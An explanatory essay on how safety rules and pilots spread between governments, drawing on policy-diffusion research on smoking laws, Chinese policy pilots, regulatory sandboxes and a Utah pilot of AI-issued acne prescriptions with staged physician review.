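# Whether safe practices spread from early adopters, and whether they survive when powerful technology becomes widely available

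## Safe practices and the technology itself spread separately

Among the governments, companies and laboratories that have the same powerful technology, a few usually adopt safe practices before most of the others. These are the early adopters. A safe practice is one that lowers the chance of serious harm or limits the damage when harm occurs, such as a licence that operators must hold or a test that a company runs before it releases a product. Some early adopters begin with a pilot, which is a limited trial in one place to show whether a rule or practice deserves wider use.

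Part of the case for adopting a technology early and carefully is that others will follow. The strength of that argument depends on whether others copy a careful early adopter and keep the substance of what they copy, and whether the copying matters once careless actors have the same technology. The answers can differ because rules and technologies spread in different ways. A rule spreads when officials or managers decide to adopt it, whereas a technology spreads when its price falls or when someone sells it or publishes the design, and a buyer can acquire the technology without adopting the rule.

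### How rules travel

Political scientists call the copying of public rules policy diffusion. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, wrote that it occurs when a country's policy decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries", meaning that one government's choice changes the likelihood that another makes the same choice. Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, argued that the field had largely settled on this definition, and that diffusion therefore requires influence. If fifty governments adopt the same rule independently, the rule has not diffused.

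Simmons and her co-authors sorted the influence into four routes. Learning means acting on evidence of results, as when a town builds a roundabout because crashes fell after a neighboring town built one. Emulation means copying others for status or legitimacy, as when a town signs a climate pledge because the towns it admires have signed. Competition means economic rivalry. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (Center for the Study of Federalism, 2024) gives the example of American states that set up lotteries because their residents were crossing the border to buy tickets. Coercion means pressure from a stronger body, as when a country must change its laws to join the European Union.

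These categories overlap. Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2022), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, accept that the four are standard but complain that scholars define and measure them inconsistently, with coercion the most contested. The distinctions are still useful because how a policy spreads affects what governments adopt. A government that has learned from a policy's results wants to reproduce them, while one that emulates may want only the appearance of doing so. Blatter and his colleagues note that countries that copy Western policies to look modern very often implement them superficially. Competition can also stop a rule from spreading if legislators fear that the firms it burdens will move elsewhere.

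Paper adoption means formally adopting a practice without doing what it requires. Simmons and colleagues cite a study by Strang and Chang of International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in the developed ones. The others lacked the money. Simmons and her colleagues suggest that these ratifications may reflect the strength of the norm more than bad faith, since governments signed up even where they could not act on it.

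### Counting holders as well as adopters

None of this says anything yet about who has the technology. For that one needs a fraction, which can go by the name of coverage:

coverage = actors who follow the safe practice ÷ all actors who hold the technology

Suppose three actors hold a technology at first and all three follow the safe practice, so coverage is 100%. Later, 21 actors hold it and nine follow the practice. Coverage has fallen to 9/21, or 43%, and the number of holders who don't follow the practice has risen from zero to twelve. Someone who counted only adopters would miss this and report a success, because the number of adopters has tripled.

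Coverage fell because only six of the 18 newcomers, a third, adopted the practice. If later arrivals keep adopting it at that rate, coverage will approach one third even if the original three actors all stick to it. With 180 newcomers instead of 18, for example, 63 of 183 actors would follow the practice, about 34%. Long-run coverage therefore depends almost entirely on what share of newcomers adopt the practice. How soon they arrive depends on the capability lag, which is the time between a leading actor reaching a capability and others having it.

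Coverage is a crude measure that gives a superpower and a hobbyist the same weight. Where a single accident can hurt everybody, the number of careless holders may matter more than their share. Coverage also depends on an accurate count of adopters. If three of the nine in the example adopted the practices only on paper, real coverage is 6/21, or 29%.

### States as laboratories

The best-known American argument for letting one place go first is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). A 1925 Oklahoma law required a licence to make or sell ice and let a state commission refuse one where existing plants already met the need. A licensed company sued Liebmann, who had no licence, and the majority ruled for Liebmann. In his dissent, which Justice Stone joined, Brandeis wrote that a single courageous state may "serve as a laboratory"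 and try social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, no court has overruled the decision, though later rulings have in effect superseded it.

The claim that a state can experiment without risk to other states was reasonable for ice. If Oklahoma's licensing scheme had failed, Oklahomans would have paid too much for ice or gone short of it, and Kansas would have been unaffected. The claim fits hazardous technology less well. A state can still try a strict rule without endangering its neighbours, but it may be in danger if one of them doesn't follow the rule.

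Brandeis was defending the right to experiment, and he said little about whether others would copy the result. He mentioned in a footnote that Arkansas had passed a similar ice law in 1929 and that legislators had introduced bills in five other states. The Arkansas courts then upheld the part of the law on rates but struck down the power to keep new firms out, which was the provision at issue in the case before Brandeis.

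In *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969), Jack Walker, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, measured how quickly states adopted new programmes. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) trace his approach to Everett Rogers's 1962 work on how farmers took up new technology. Walker gathered the adoption dates of 88 programmes, from highway departments to civil rights laws. For each programme, the first state to adopt it scored 0, the last scored 1, and the others scored the fraction of the time between those two dates that had passed when they adopted it. He averaged each state's scores and subtracted the average from 1, so a higher figure meant that a state tended to adopt programmes earlier. New York ranked first with 0.656 and Mississippi last with 0.298, although Mississippi had been the first state to enact a general sales tax.

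The states that adopted quickly tended to be larger, richer and more urban. Walker explained the remaining differences by arguing that officials, short of time and swamped with information, look for a place like their own that has already dealt with the problem. Their decisions therefore depend heavily on which places they consider similar. Missouri's teachers' association knew that neighbouring Illinois gave its schools more money, but preferred to point out how well Missouri compared with Arkansas and Oklahoma. Walker described such groups as leagues, each with a regional leader and its followers. An early adopter outside a state's league probably has little influence on that state.

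Walker also found that diffusion was speeding up. Programmes that began to spread between 1870 and 1899 took an average of 52.3 years to get from the first adopter to the last, while those from 1930 to 1966 took 25.6. A small part of this fall is an artefact, as he acknowledged, because slow states had not yet adopted some of the newer programmes. Most of the fall came from late adopters, since the time the first twenty states needed fell only from 22.9 years to 18.4. That is still slow if the technology itself spreads in five years.

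Two features of the study limit what it can show about safe practices. Walker counted every enactment as an adoption, whatever came of it. Oklahoma therefore counts as having adopted a civil rights commission, though its legislature, which was following other states, gave the commission only $2,500 to run on. He also included only programmes that at least twenty states had enacted. That was reasonable for his purpose, but it excludes programmes that no other state copied, so the data can't show how common those are, which is what an early adopter would most like to know.

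### Copying or common cause

Shared errors can prove that one state copied another's law. In 1931 California passed a "fair trade" law, which let manufacturers set minimum retail prices. Twenty states adopted it word for word or nearly so, and Walker reports that ten of them reproduced two serious typographical errors in the original.

Most rules don't show whether they were copied. If two countries tighten their rules for chemical plants in the year after a large explosion, the second may have copied the first, or both may have reacted to the same news. Even without an explosion, two cautious electorates might choose the same rule without any contact. Arkansas and Oklahoma are neighbours with hot summers, so the resemblance between their ice laws is weak evidence of copying. Comparative researchers call the difficulty of telling copying from independent choice Galton's problem. *Taking 'Galton's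 Problem' Seriously* (Braun and Gilardi, 2006) uses the term "spurious diffusion" for independent decisions that look like copying.

Their model shows why the two are so hard to tell apart. A government replaces its present policy with a new one when

*nU*(new) − *mU*(old) > *C*/*p*

*U* is the value of each policy to the decision makers, counting both votes and agreement with their own views. *m* and *n* are the effectiveness of the old and new policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. *C* is the cost of changing, and *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. In an invented case, let both values of *U* be 1, *m* 0.6, *n* 0.7 and *C*/*p* 0.2. The left side is 0.1, which is less than *C*/*p*, so the government does nothing. If an accident then reveals weaknesses in the old policy and *m* drops to 0.4, the left side rises to 0.3 and the government acts. Every other government in the same position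 also acts, without needing to consult the others. If instead there is no accident but a neighbour's good results raise the estimate of *n* to 0.9, the left side is again 0.3. An observer who sees only the date of the new law cannot tell whether an accident or a neighbour's results led to it.

The same difficulty arises in published research on policy diffusion. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, compared a model in which governments learn only from their own experience with one in which they also learn from each other's. The results were similar enough that the researchers concluded much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have arisen without it. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, encountered the same ambiguity in 602 state policies from seven decades. From 1950 to 2000, a state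 was more likely to adopt a policy if nearby states or states with similar voters already had. Either learning or shared preferences would produce that pattern. Since 2000, they find, the strongest predictor has been party alignment.

Timing is the easiest evidence to gather that can help distinguish learning from a common cause. If an accident is the common cause, adoptions should cluster after it, regardless of who went first. If governments are learning from the pioneer, adoptions should come after its results and depend on whether they were good. But a delay alone is weak evidence of learning, because legislatures are slow for many reasons.

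Comparison with non-adopters works better, provided the two groups faced the same pressures and differed in their exposure to the pioneer. Gilardi also recommends looking for diffusion where there should be none. His example is work by Lloyd, Simmons and Stewart on laws against human trafficking. Traffickers travel by road, and one country's crackdown can push them into the next, so the researchers expected such laws to spread between countries with many road connections, and found that they did. They then ran the same test on related laws for which roads should make no difference, such as those on victim protection and money laundering, and found no effect. If the laws had only appeared to spread because the connected countries were alike, road connections should have predicted the related laws too.

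The cleanest method is to choose at random who gets the information, so that other differences between the groups balance out on average. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) did this in *How Research Affects Policy* with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention. They invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and 37.9% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether the letters were in use. In the control group, 32% of municipalities used them, and attending the session raised the probability of use by ten percentage points. Attending had no effect on the use of financial incentives for taxpayers, which counts against the idea that the session simply got mayors thinking about tax.

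That is good evidence that information alone can change what a government does. But this case differs from the spread of a safety rule. The mayors heard about research findings rather than watching a neighbour go first, and a reminder letter is cheap and doesn't drive businesses out of town. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether information would have as much effect on a policy that is expensive or hard to carry out.

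## How governments copy one another's safety rules

Smoking restrictions are a better guide to safety rules than tax reminder letters because somebody has to bear their cost. A restaurant that turns smokers away may lose them to the next town, and its owner will complain to the mayor. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) tracked three kinds of antismoking rule in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and rules that made it harder for minors to buy cigarettes. These rules could have spread by any of the four routes, and most earlier researchers had tested only one at a time.

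Shipan and Volden gave each route its own measure:

- For learning, they took the share of the state's population living in cities that already had the rule.
- For competition, they added up the population of cities within ten miles that lacked the rule and divided it by the city's own population. If neither has the rule, a town beside a city five times its size scores 5, and the city scores 0.2.
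- For imitation, their name for emulation, they checked whether the nearest larger city in the state had acted. For Oakland that is San Francisco.
- For coercion, they recorded whether the state had its own law, and whether it had barred cities from passing theirs, which American lawyers call preemption.

They then estimated how each measure changed the odds that a city without a rule would adopt one in a given year, controlling for the city's size, income and education, and for smoking rates and lobbying in the state. The average chance of adoption was about 1.5% a year, so a 50% rise in the odds is almost the same as a 50% rise in the chance. The table gives the effects, some converted from the published coefficients.

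| Route | What changes | Effect on odds, tested alone | Tested with the other routes | Using the situation two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 10 points more of the state's population covered | +49% | +38% | +28% |
| Competition | One standard deviation more neighbours without the rule | −33% | −26% | −21% |
| Imitation | Nearest larger city has the rule | about +200% | +58% | +28% |
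| Coercion | State has its own law | −26% | −29% | −34% |
| Coercion | State bars local rules | −94% | −94% | −94% |

When a model tests only imitation, a larger neighbour's rule appears to triple the odds that a city adopts one. Most of that effect disappears when the model also includes learning, because a city whose larger neighbour has acted usually has other examples in the state to learn from.

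The figures record whether a city adopted a rule, but not how strict the rule was. An outright ban on smoking in government buildings counts the same as a rule that limits smoking to designated areas, so a city that copied a strict rule in a weaker form still appears as an adopter.

### Learning from results

One weakness of the learning measure is that it counts the people who live under a rule whether or not the rule works. Shipan and Volden call this count the "opportunity to learn". They think it is good enough for smoking rules, because cities hardly ever repealed them and health researchers found that they could reduce smoking without costing restaurants money. The measure could mislead for a rule with a more mixed record. Galton's problem also remains. If a state's voters turn against smoking, many of its cities may act within a few years, and the measure will rise even if none of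 them looked at what the others did.

Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, had already tested the effect of success more directly, using the Children's Health Insurance Program, which helps American states insure poor children. For each year from 1998 to 2001, Volden paired every state with every other and checked whether one had made its programme more like the other's. States were more likely to copy a successful programme than a failing one. They also copied states with similar politics, populations and budgets, not only their neighbours, which fits Walker's account of officials looking for a place like their own.

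Evidence of another state's success mattered more for changes that lowered a programme's costs than for changes that raised them. Legislators may study other states' records most closely when they hope to save money. This finding is discouraging for safety rules, since most of them raise costs.

The Center for the Study of Federalism points out that legislators may also copy a law because they expect it to help them win re-election. If a rule cuts accidents but the governor who signed it loses the next election, other governors may give more weight to the loss than to the drop in accidents.

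In all of this work, shared pressures could explain some of the apparent copying. The Brazilian trial by Hjort and colleagues is stronger evidence of learning than adoption dates are, because inviting mayors at random balanced these pressures between the invited and uninvited groups.

Its estimate of a ten-point rise is not very precise, though. The standard error is 5.3 points, so a 95% interval runs from about zero to 21. The estimate also applies only to mayors who attended the session. Fewer than two in five of those invited did, so the invitation probably raised the use of reminder letters by about four points among all those invited.

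Other findings make the result more believable. The estimate was nearly the same whether the researchers relied on the mayors' answers or on those of their tax staff. In the follow-up survey, officials' guesses about the letters' effect were about 20% closer to the figure presented at the session if their municipality's mayor had attended it. That held for the tax staff as well, so the mayors had presumably passed the information on. Even so, Hjort and his colleagues accept that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

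They ran a separate experiment on beliefs with 764 local officials, mostly mayors. Each official estimated the effect of a programme for young children, saw the result of a real study and estimated again. On average, officials gave the study about a third of the weight in their new estimate and gave their earlier opinion most of the rest. About a quarter didn't change their estimate. Officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but they gave the same weight to studies from the United States as to studies from developing countries.

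Braun and Gilardi's inequality shows why a reminder letter is easier to adopt than a costly safety rule. A government acts when its expected gain exceeds *C*/*p*, the cost of changing divided by the chance of success. Suppose that a good study raises the expected gain from zero to 0.1. For a letter, *C*/*p* might be 0.05, so the study is enough to make the government act. A rule that makes factories install new equipment costs more, and the factories will oppose it, so *C*/*p* might be 0.5. The same study would then raise the mayor's expected gain, but not enough to change the policy. The letters also bring in money that a mayor can count within a year or two, whereas the benefit of a safety rule is accidents that don't happen, some of them in other towns.

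Even cheap policies with good evidence often go unused. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to their communications. The cities adopted the change they had tested in only 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes they adopted, though experts and practitioners had both expected it to matter more. The best predictor of adoption was that the trial had altered a message the city already sent, rather than creating a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia more than cost, because they found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send.

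These cities mostly did not use the results of their own trials. If safety rules work the same way, officials are more likely to adopt a new practice as a change to an inspection they already carry out than as a new inspection.

### Why imitation faded

Shipan and Volden compare imitation to a child jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did, without caring how the brother's jump turned out. They expected imitation among cities to be quick for the same reason. A town that wants to resemble San Francisco doesn't need to wait to see whether San Francisco's rule works, so it either copies the rule soon or finds a newer way to resemble the city. Evidence of a rule's results takes longer to arrive but stays useful, and a neighbour without the rule remains a competitor until it adopts one.

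To test this, they replaced each measure with its value from two years earlier. The coefficient for imitation fell by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. The imitation estimates are imprecise, so some of the drop could be chance, but the pattern matches their prediction. An early adopter that others admire can therefore expect most of its imitators to follow soon. Governments that adopt later are more likely to be waiting for evidence or for their neighbours to act.

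Small cities imitated more than large ones. A larger neighbour's rule raised the odds of adoption by 59% in a city of 50,000 people and by 34% in a city of 500,000, and it had no effect at about 1.2 million. Learning had more effect in large cities. Each extra percentage point of the state's population under a rule raised the odds by 3.2% in the smaller city and 4.7% in the larger one. Shipan and Volden attribute this to the bigger and more professional governments of large cities. They worry that small cities end up with rules designed for somewhere else.

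### Competition and fear of losing business

Competition for business between neighbouring cities made them less likely to adopt smoking rules, mostly when the cities were small. When two adjoining cities each had 50,000 people, the lack of a rule in one lowered the other's odds of adopting one by about 4%. At 147,000 people each, the effect disappeared. Large cities have more varied economies, and their neighbours are usually too small to take much business from them.

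The cities seem to have feared losing customers, though research on restaurants' takings suggests this fear was often mistaken. Shipan and Volden also found no sign that cities held back to attract smokers from neighbours that had restricted smoking. So the rivalry was defensive, and a few early adopters whose restaurants stayed full could have weakened it. But where a safety rule does drive business away, watching an early adopter will confirm the fear.

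### Pressure from above

State coercion lowered local adoption in this study, but its effect on safety depends on what the state did. When a state passes its own smoking law, a city has less reason to pass another, and its residents are covered anyway. Preemption, which stops cities from passing stricter laws of their own, can leave residents with a weak rule or none. The tobacco industry sought preemption from state legislatures because it was losing fights over smoking laws in cities.

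North Carolina's preemption law unintentionally led local governments to pass more rules, because it gave them three months to pass ones that would survive it. They passed 89 in that time, compared with 16 in all the years before.

A higher level of government can also push lower ones to adopt a rule. In *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), Shipan and Volden examined the Synar Amendment, which Congress passed in 1992. It required states to have effective bans on cigarette sales to minors or risk losing federal grants for treating substance abuse. Afterwards, the odds that a state would restrict sales of loose cigarettes, which young people can more easily afford, tripled. Laws on smoking in restaurants and government buildings, which the amendment didn't cover, showed no such rise. This comparison, of a kind Gilardi recommends, makes the threat of losing federal money a likelier explanation than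 a general turn against smoking.

### From cities up to states

In that paper, Shipan and Volden mainly studied the reverse influence, whether city rules make a state law more likely. They describe two possible effects. In a snowball effect, each city that acts makes a state law more likely, because it shows that the rule is workable and politically safe, and because businesses under a local rule want their competitors under it too. According to an earlier study they quote, the experience of places with local laws reassured state politicians in New York: "The restaurant industry did not collapse, plants did not close". In a pressure valve effect, each city that acts makes a state law less likely, because the people who most wanted the rule now have it where they live and stop campaigning.

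Across all fifty states from 1975 to 2000, city rules had no clear average effect on state laws because two opposing effects cancelled each other out. Which one prevailed depended on how professional the state's legislature was, meaning how well it paid its members, how much staff they had and how long its sessions lasted.

The effect of local restaurant rules on the chance of a state law varied widely with legislators' salaries (in year-2000 dollars). Where legislators were unpaid, a state had a 4% chance each year of passing a law if no city had acted, and almost no chance once local rules covered half the population. Where they earned $35,000, the chance stayed at about 2.5% regardless of local rules. Where they earned $70,000, it rose from under 2% to more than 16%. On the researchers' broader index of professionalism, the pressure valve effect prevailed in just over half the states,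 the two effects roughly balanced in about a third, and the snowball effect clearly prevailed in only the few that remained.

Health lobbies mattered in a similar way, though the evidence is thinner. When local rules on loose cigarettes covered another 10% of a state's population, the odds of a state law fell by 56% if health groups were not among the state's twenty most influential lobbies, but rose by about 16% if they were in the top ten. For restaurants and government buildings, the effect of local rules did not vary with lobby strength to a statistically significant degree. The ranking of lobbies also came from a single year, 1994.

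Early adopters can delay a wider rule by satisfying the people who would have fought for it. In a state with unpaid legislators, a campaign that wins over cities with half the population may leave the other half without the rule for a long time. Shipan and Volden advise health campaigners in such states not to limit themselves to city councils.

According to a study of state smoking laws, a law in one state doesn't reduce the pressure for a law in another, since it does nothing for the other state's residents. The study's data fit this argument. For a state with four neighbours, each additional neighbour with a smoking law raised the odds of adoption by 59%. Hazards that cross borders could be an exception, because one state's rule would also give its neighbours some protection.

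### When a rule belongs to a party

Smoking laws spread mostly before American state politics became as partisan as it is now. DellaVigna and Kim's data run from the 1950s to 2020, so they can compare the two periods. For each policy and each state that lacked it, they checked whether adopters were over-represented among the most similar third of the other states. For example, if 16 states have adopted a policy and five of them are among the 15 nearest states, that is about what chance would produce, and the score is close to 0. If ten of them are, the score is close to 1. They scored similarity of population and economy, of voting and of party control in the same way, so the effects are comparable.

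Geography still mattered after 2000. Moving from 0 to 1 on the geographic score raised the odds of adoption by about 43% in the 1970s and 52% in the 2010s. Politics came to matter more. The same move on the voting score raised the odds by about 11% in the 1970s and 62% in the 2010s. For states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers, adoption by other states under the same party raised the odds by about 90% in the 2010s. For states with divided control, adoption by other divided states did not predict adoption.

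DellaVigna and Kim tested whether the effect of party control arose because voters had sorted themselves into like-minded states. Adding survey data on voters' policy views and data on migration between states hardly changed the effect. When one party gained full control of a state between 1990 and 2020, the state became about two percentage points more likely to adopt policies that leaned that party's way, relative to policies that leaned the other way. The chance of adopting neutral policies did not change. They found no such partisan effect between 1950 and 1989.

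States' decisions to join Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, have become more partisan. When the programme began in 1966, 37 states joined within two years, and a state's voting record did not predict when it joined. The expansion under the Affordable Care Act of 2010 was at least as good a bargain for states, since the federal government paid the full cost of covering newly eligible people until 2016 and 90% after that. Republican-voting states still joined late or not at all, even though a larger share of their residents stood to benefit.

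The way public health rules spread between states has also changed. DellaVigna and Kim compared 28 vaccination policies that states had adopted since 1980 with 76 COVID-19 policies from 2019 to 2021, such as mask requirements and school closures. The vaccination policies spread between nearby states or states with similar populations, and party made no difference. For the COVID-19 policies, party control mattered most.

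Once a safety rule becomes partisan, good results may do little to spread it. Party now plays a significant role in the spread of both effective and ineffective policies, among those that economists had evaluated. DellaVigna and Kim simulated the spread of a law from California. Under the adoption patterns of the 1990s, it spread through the West and to states with similar populations, such as Florida. Under those of the 2010s, it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it.

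Early adoption figures can hide this because policies now spread faster. The share of policies that reached between 11 and 20 states within ten years has risen since 2000, but the share that went beyond 20 has not. A partisan rule can therefore look successful for several years, then stall with more than half the states uncovered. It may gain a few more states as elections change who governs, and those gains may last because states rarely repeal laws.

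Most of these findings describe patterns and don't establish causes, as DellaVigna and Kim say. If the patterns hold, who adopts a rule second matters a good deal. One state governed by the other party may do more to spread the rule than several governed by the early adopter's own party, because the other party's states are likely to follow its example.

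## Why a successful pilot may fail elsewhere

A government that learns from an early adopter assumes that the results will carry over. Officials don't always check this assumption. The Brazilian officials who trusted American studies as much as studies from developing countries were probably not unusual. Results can fail to carry over even within one country, and the largest body of evidence on this comes from China.

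Since the 1980s, China's central government has tried out most major reforms in a few places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally, a method known as going "from point to surface". Wang and Yang (2025) examined what the government learns from these trials in *Policy Experimentation in China*. They used 19,812 government documents issued between 1980 and 2020 to build a database of 633 pilots launched by 98 central ministries and commissions. About 54% of the pilots led to a national policy. Most of the detailed estimates come from an earlier working paper of the same name, Wang and Yang (2021).

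### Richer places and extra effort

The commission that oversees many of these pilots says that the sites "should be fairly representative". Wang and Yang tested this by comparing income per person in each pilot's sites with income elsewhere in the year before the pilot began. They compared city and county sites only with others in the same province. The sites were richer on average in 80.7% of the pilots, whereas random selection would give about half. In 50.5% of the pilots, the difference in income was so large that random selection would produce one like it no more than 10% of the time. The carbon trading pilot that began in 2011, for example, took place in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and four other places, all among the most developed in the country.

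The bias toward rich places was stronger for policies whose future was still uncertain, where a fair test matters most. Wanting a smooth launch might be a good reason to start in rich places when a ministry has already decided on a policy, but politics explains more of the bias. Local leaders who took part in a successful pilot had a 22.3% higher chance of promotion, and cities joined more pilots when their leaders had better career prospects. When a new minister took office, provinces where that minister had once worked received 28.8% more of the ministry's pilots. Wang and Yang estimate that such conflicts of interest account for nearly half of the bias.

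Local leaders also worked harder on pilots than on ordinary policies. Wang and Yang matched each pilot to a category of county spending, such as agriculture or infrastructure. Each additional pilot raised spending in its category by about 5%, relative to the county's other spending and to the same category in other counties. The increase was larger where the leader had more to gain from promotion. When a policy went national, counties that had not hosted the pilot showed no such increase.

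This would matter little if the central government allowed for it. To test whether it did, Wang and Yang looked for events that could improve a site's results but had nothing to do with the policy. One was a windfall from land sales, which depended on a county's terrain and national interest rates. They estimate that doubling a site's land revenue made the policy 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. The other was a change of local leader after the pilot had begun. If the new leader's career incentives were one standard deviation stronger, the chance of national adoption rose by 7.1 percentage points. Changes of leader before the pilot had no such effect. The government apparently credited the policy with results that came from extra land revenue and ambitious leaders.

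Once the policies went national, their effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller outside the pilot sites than inside them. Some of the drop may be due to chance, since ministries are more likely to adopt a policy whose pilot happened to go well. Places that resembled the pilot sites gained more.

Results from a pilot's early sites can be misleading. Between 2003 and 2013, more than 1,100 counties joined a finance reform pilot that let provinces deal with them directly instead of through the cities above them. The reform helped richer counties grow but hurt growth in poorer ones. The first counties to join were much richer than average, so the reform would have looked like a success after two years. Those that joined later were poorer. The government never extended the reform nationally, but Wang and Yang project that the gains and losses would have cancelled out if it had.

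Wang and Yang didn't test whether China would have done better without pilots. The bias isn't inevitable, since they cite research that found little of it in trials of cash transfers and small loans run by two research organisations, whose staff did not stand to be promoted for a good result. Growth is also an indirect measure of whether many policies work, and a safety rule might transfer better or worse than an economic one.

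Policies can also spread for reasons unrelated to their results. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced policy ideas through 3.7 million Chinese documents from 2004 to 2020. Other places adopted a policy at a rate about 40% lower after the politician who created it left office, though the policy itself hadn't changed. Cities whose leaders were rivals for promotion learned less from each other. Orders from Beijing can overcome that rivalry, but they also reach places the policy doesn't suit, and have put wind farms in provinces with little wind.

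### Separating the rule from its setting

The effect measured in a pilot combines three things: what the practice achieves under ordinary conditions, what the site's advantages add, and what people add by trying harder while they are being watched. A pilot at a single favourable site measures only the total, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Suppose a ministry pilots a new inspection rule for chemical plants in a wealthy district with experienced inspectors, and accidents fall by 10 a year for every 1,000 plants. A sceptical official then repeats the pilot in an ordinary district and keeps counting accidents in both districts after the ministry stops watching. The table gives the invented results.

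| Accidents prevented a year per 1,000 plants | While the ministry watches | After it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy district | 10 | 7 |
| Ordinary district | 6 | 3 |

The rule alone prevents three accidents, as the ordinary district shows when nobody is watching. The wealthy district prevents four more than the ordinary one, whether or not anyone is watching, and attention prevents another three in either district. The first pilot had both advantages, so it prevented 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 accidents. Another ordinary district that copies the rule because of that pilot will expect to prevent 10 accidents, but without the attention it will prevent only 3.

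The site has an advantage here because the rule works better in the wealthy district. A lower starting accident rate would not be enough to give the site this advantage, because the pilot compares each district with its own past.

In practice, the effects of site and effort are rarely this easy to separate. If the wealthy district's inspectors are conscientious anyway, its figure might fall only from 10 to 9 when the ministry stops watching, and the effect of the ministry's attention would then depend on the district. In China, the richer sites also tended to have more ambitious leaders, so Wang and Yang could not cleanly determine how much of the 74% drop was due to site and how much to effort.

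A government that copies the rule can also reproduce some of the pilot site's other advantages. It can pay for some of them, such as training for inspectors, and keep up some of the attention through regular audits. But it has to know that these contributed to the pilot's success, and an early adopter that wants credit for its rule has little reason to mention them.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms try out new products on real customers under relaxed rules and a regulator's close supervision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first one for financial technology in 2015 and opened it to applications in 2016. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025), a review of the decade that followed, cites a count of more than 50 countries that have set up their own. The idea has also spread to self-driving cars, legal services and AI.

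Sandboxes spread well before there was good evidence that they worked. The UK regulator published a favourable assessment of its own sandbox in 2017, but economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, wrote years later that there was still little systematic evidence on whether sandboxes helped firms. Their own study found that firms in the UK sandbox raised more capital. They couldn't rule out that investors treated admission as the regulator's endorsement, in which case a sandbox that admitted everyone would lose this benefit. Allen points out that such studies also don't measure whether customers were better off.

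A less favourable 2019 report from a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre found that sandboxes were "neither necessary nor sufficient" for giving more people access to financial services, and that regulators could settle most of the questions without a live test. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would take. One would expect this mistake from governments that had copied the idea without asking the early adopters what resources it required.

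Taiwan's case looks like emulation. According to a post on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2020), its legislature had a strong incentive to gain legitimacy by borrowing foreign "success stories", and the UK, Australia and Singapore had appealing ones. Competition probably played a part elsewhere, since a country can use a sandbox to show that it welcomes new firms. There is also some coercion in the European Union, whose 2024 AI Act requires member states to set up AI sandboxes or share one.

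So fashion explains the spread of regulatory sandboxes better than evidence does, at least in the early years. But the World Bank's *Four years and counting* argues that sandboxes can still supply evidence for new regulation where existing rules are unclear or missing. Allen, a long-standing critic, doubts that regulators learn much. Firms choose to apply, so a sandbox can't show how a regulator should handle firms that claim the law doesn't cover them. Regulators may also want the firms they picked to succeed, which could make them reluctant to share bad news with other regulators.

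The close supervision also makes the results harder to copy. Allen describes research on Canada, where regulators kept using sandbox tools to oversee cryptocurrency trading platforms long after the firms had officially left the sandbox. If that supervision never ends, nobody learns how the product performs without it.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

As part of its AI sandbox, Utah began a pilot in October 2026 in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the state's rules for this one company for twelve months and states that the arrangement is not an endorsement.

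Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription before the patient gets it.
- Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
- From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a human.

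To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first two stages last at least twelve weeks in total, so the third can't begin before late December 2026.

Another state could learn from this how often physicians disagree with the AI, and on which patients. It could also copy the design, which may be more useful than the result. Utah has already had to adjust the design of an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, physicians originally had to check 250 renewals in total before the AI could act alone. Now they must check 250 in each group of medications, so easy cases with one kind of drug no longer count towards another. A second state can adopt the revised requirement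 from the start.

We can learn little about rare harms from so few patients. If none of 500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170 (at 95% confidence), or about 6,000 reactions among a million patients. The real rate is probably far lower, given doctors' decades of experience with these creams, but that experience doesn't extend to an AI that prescribes stronger drugs. If physicians agree with the AI on 95 of the first 100 patients, the long-run agreement rate could still be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Physicians who see the AI's answer first may also be inclined to accept it.

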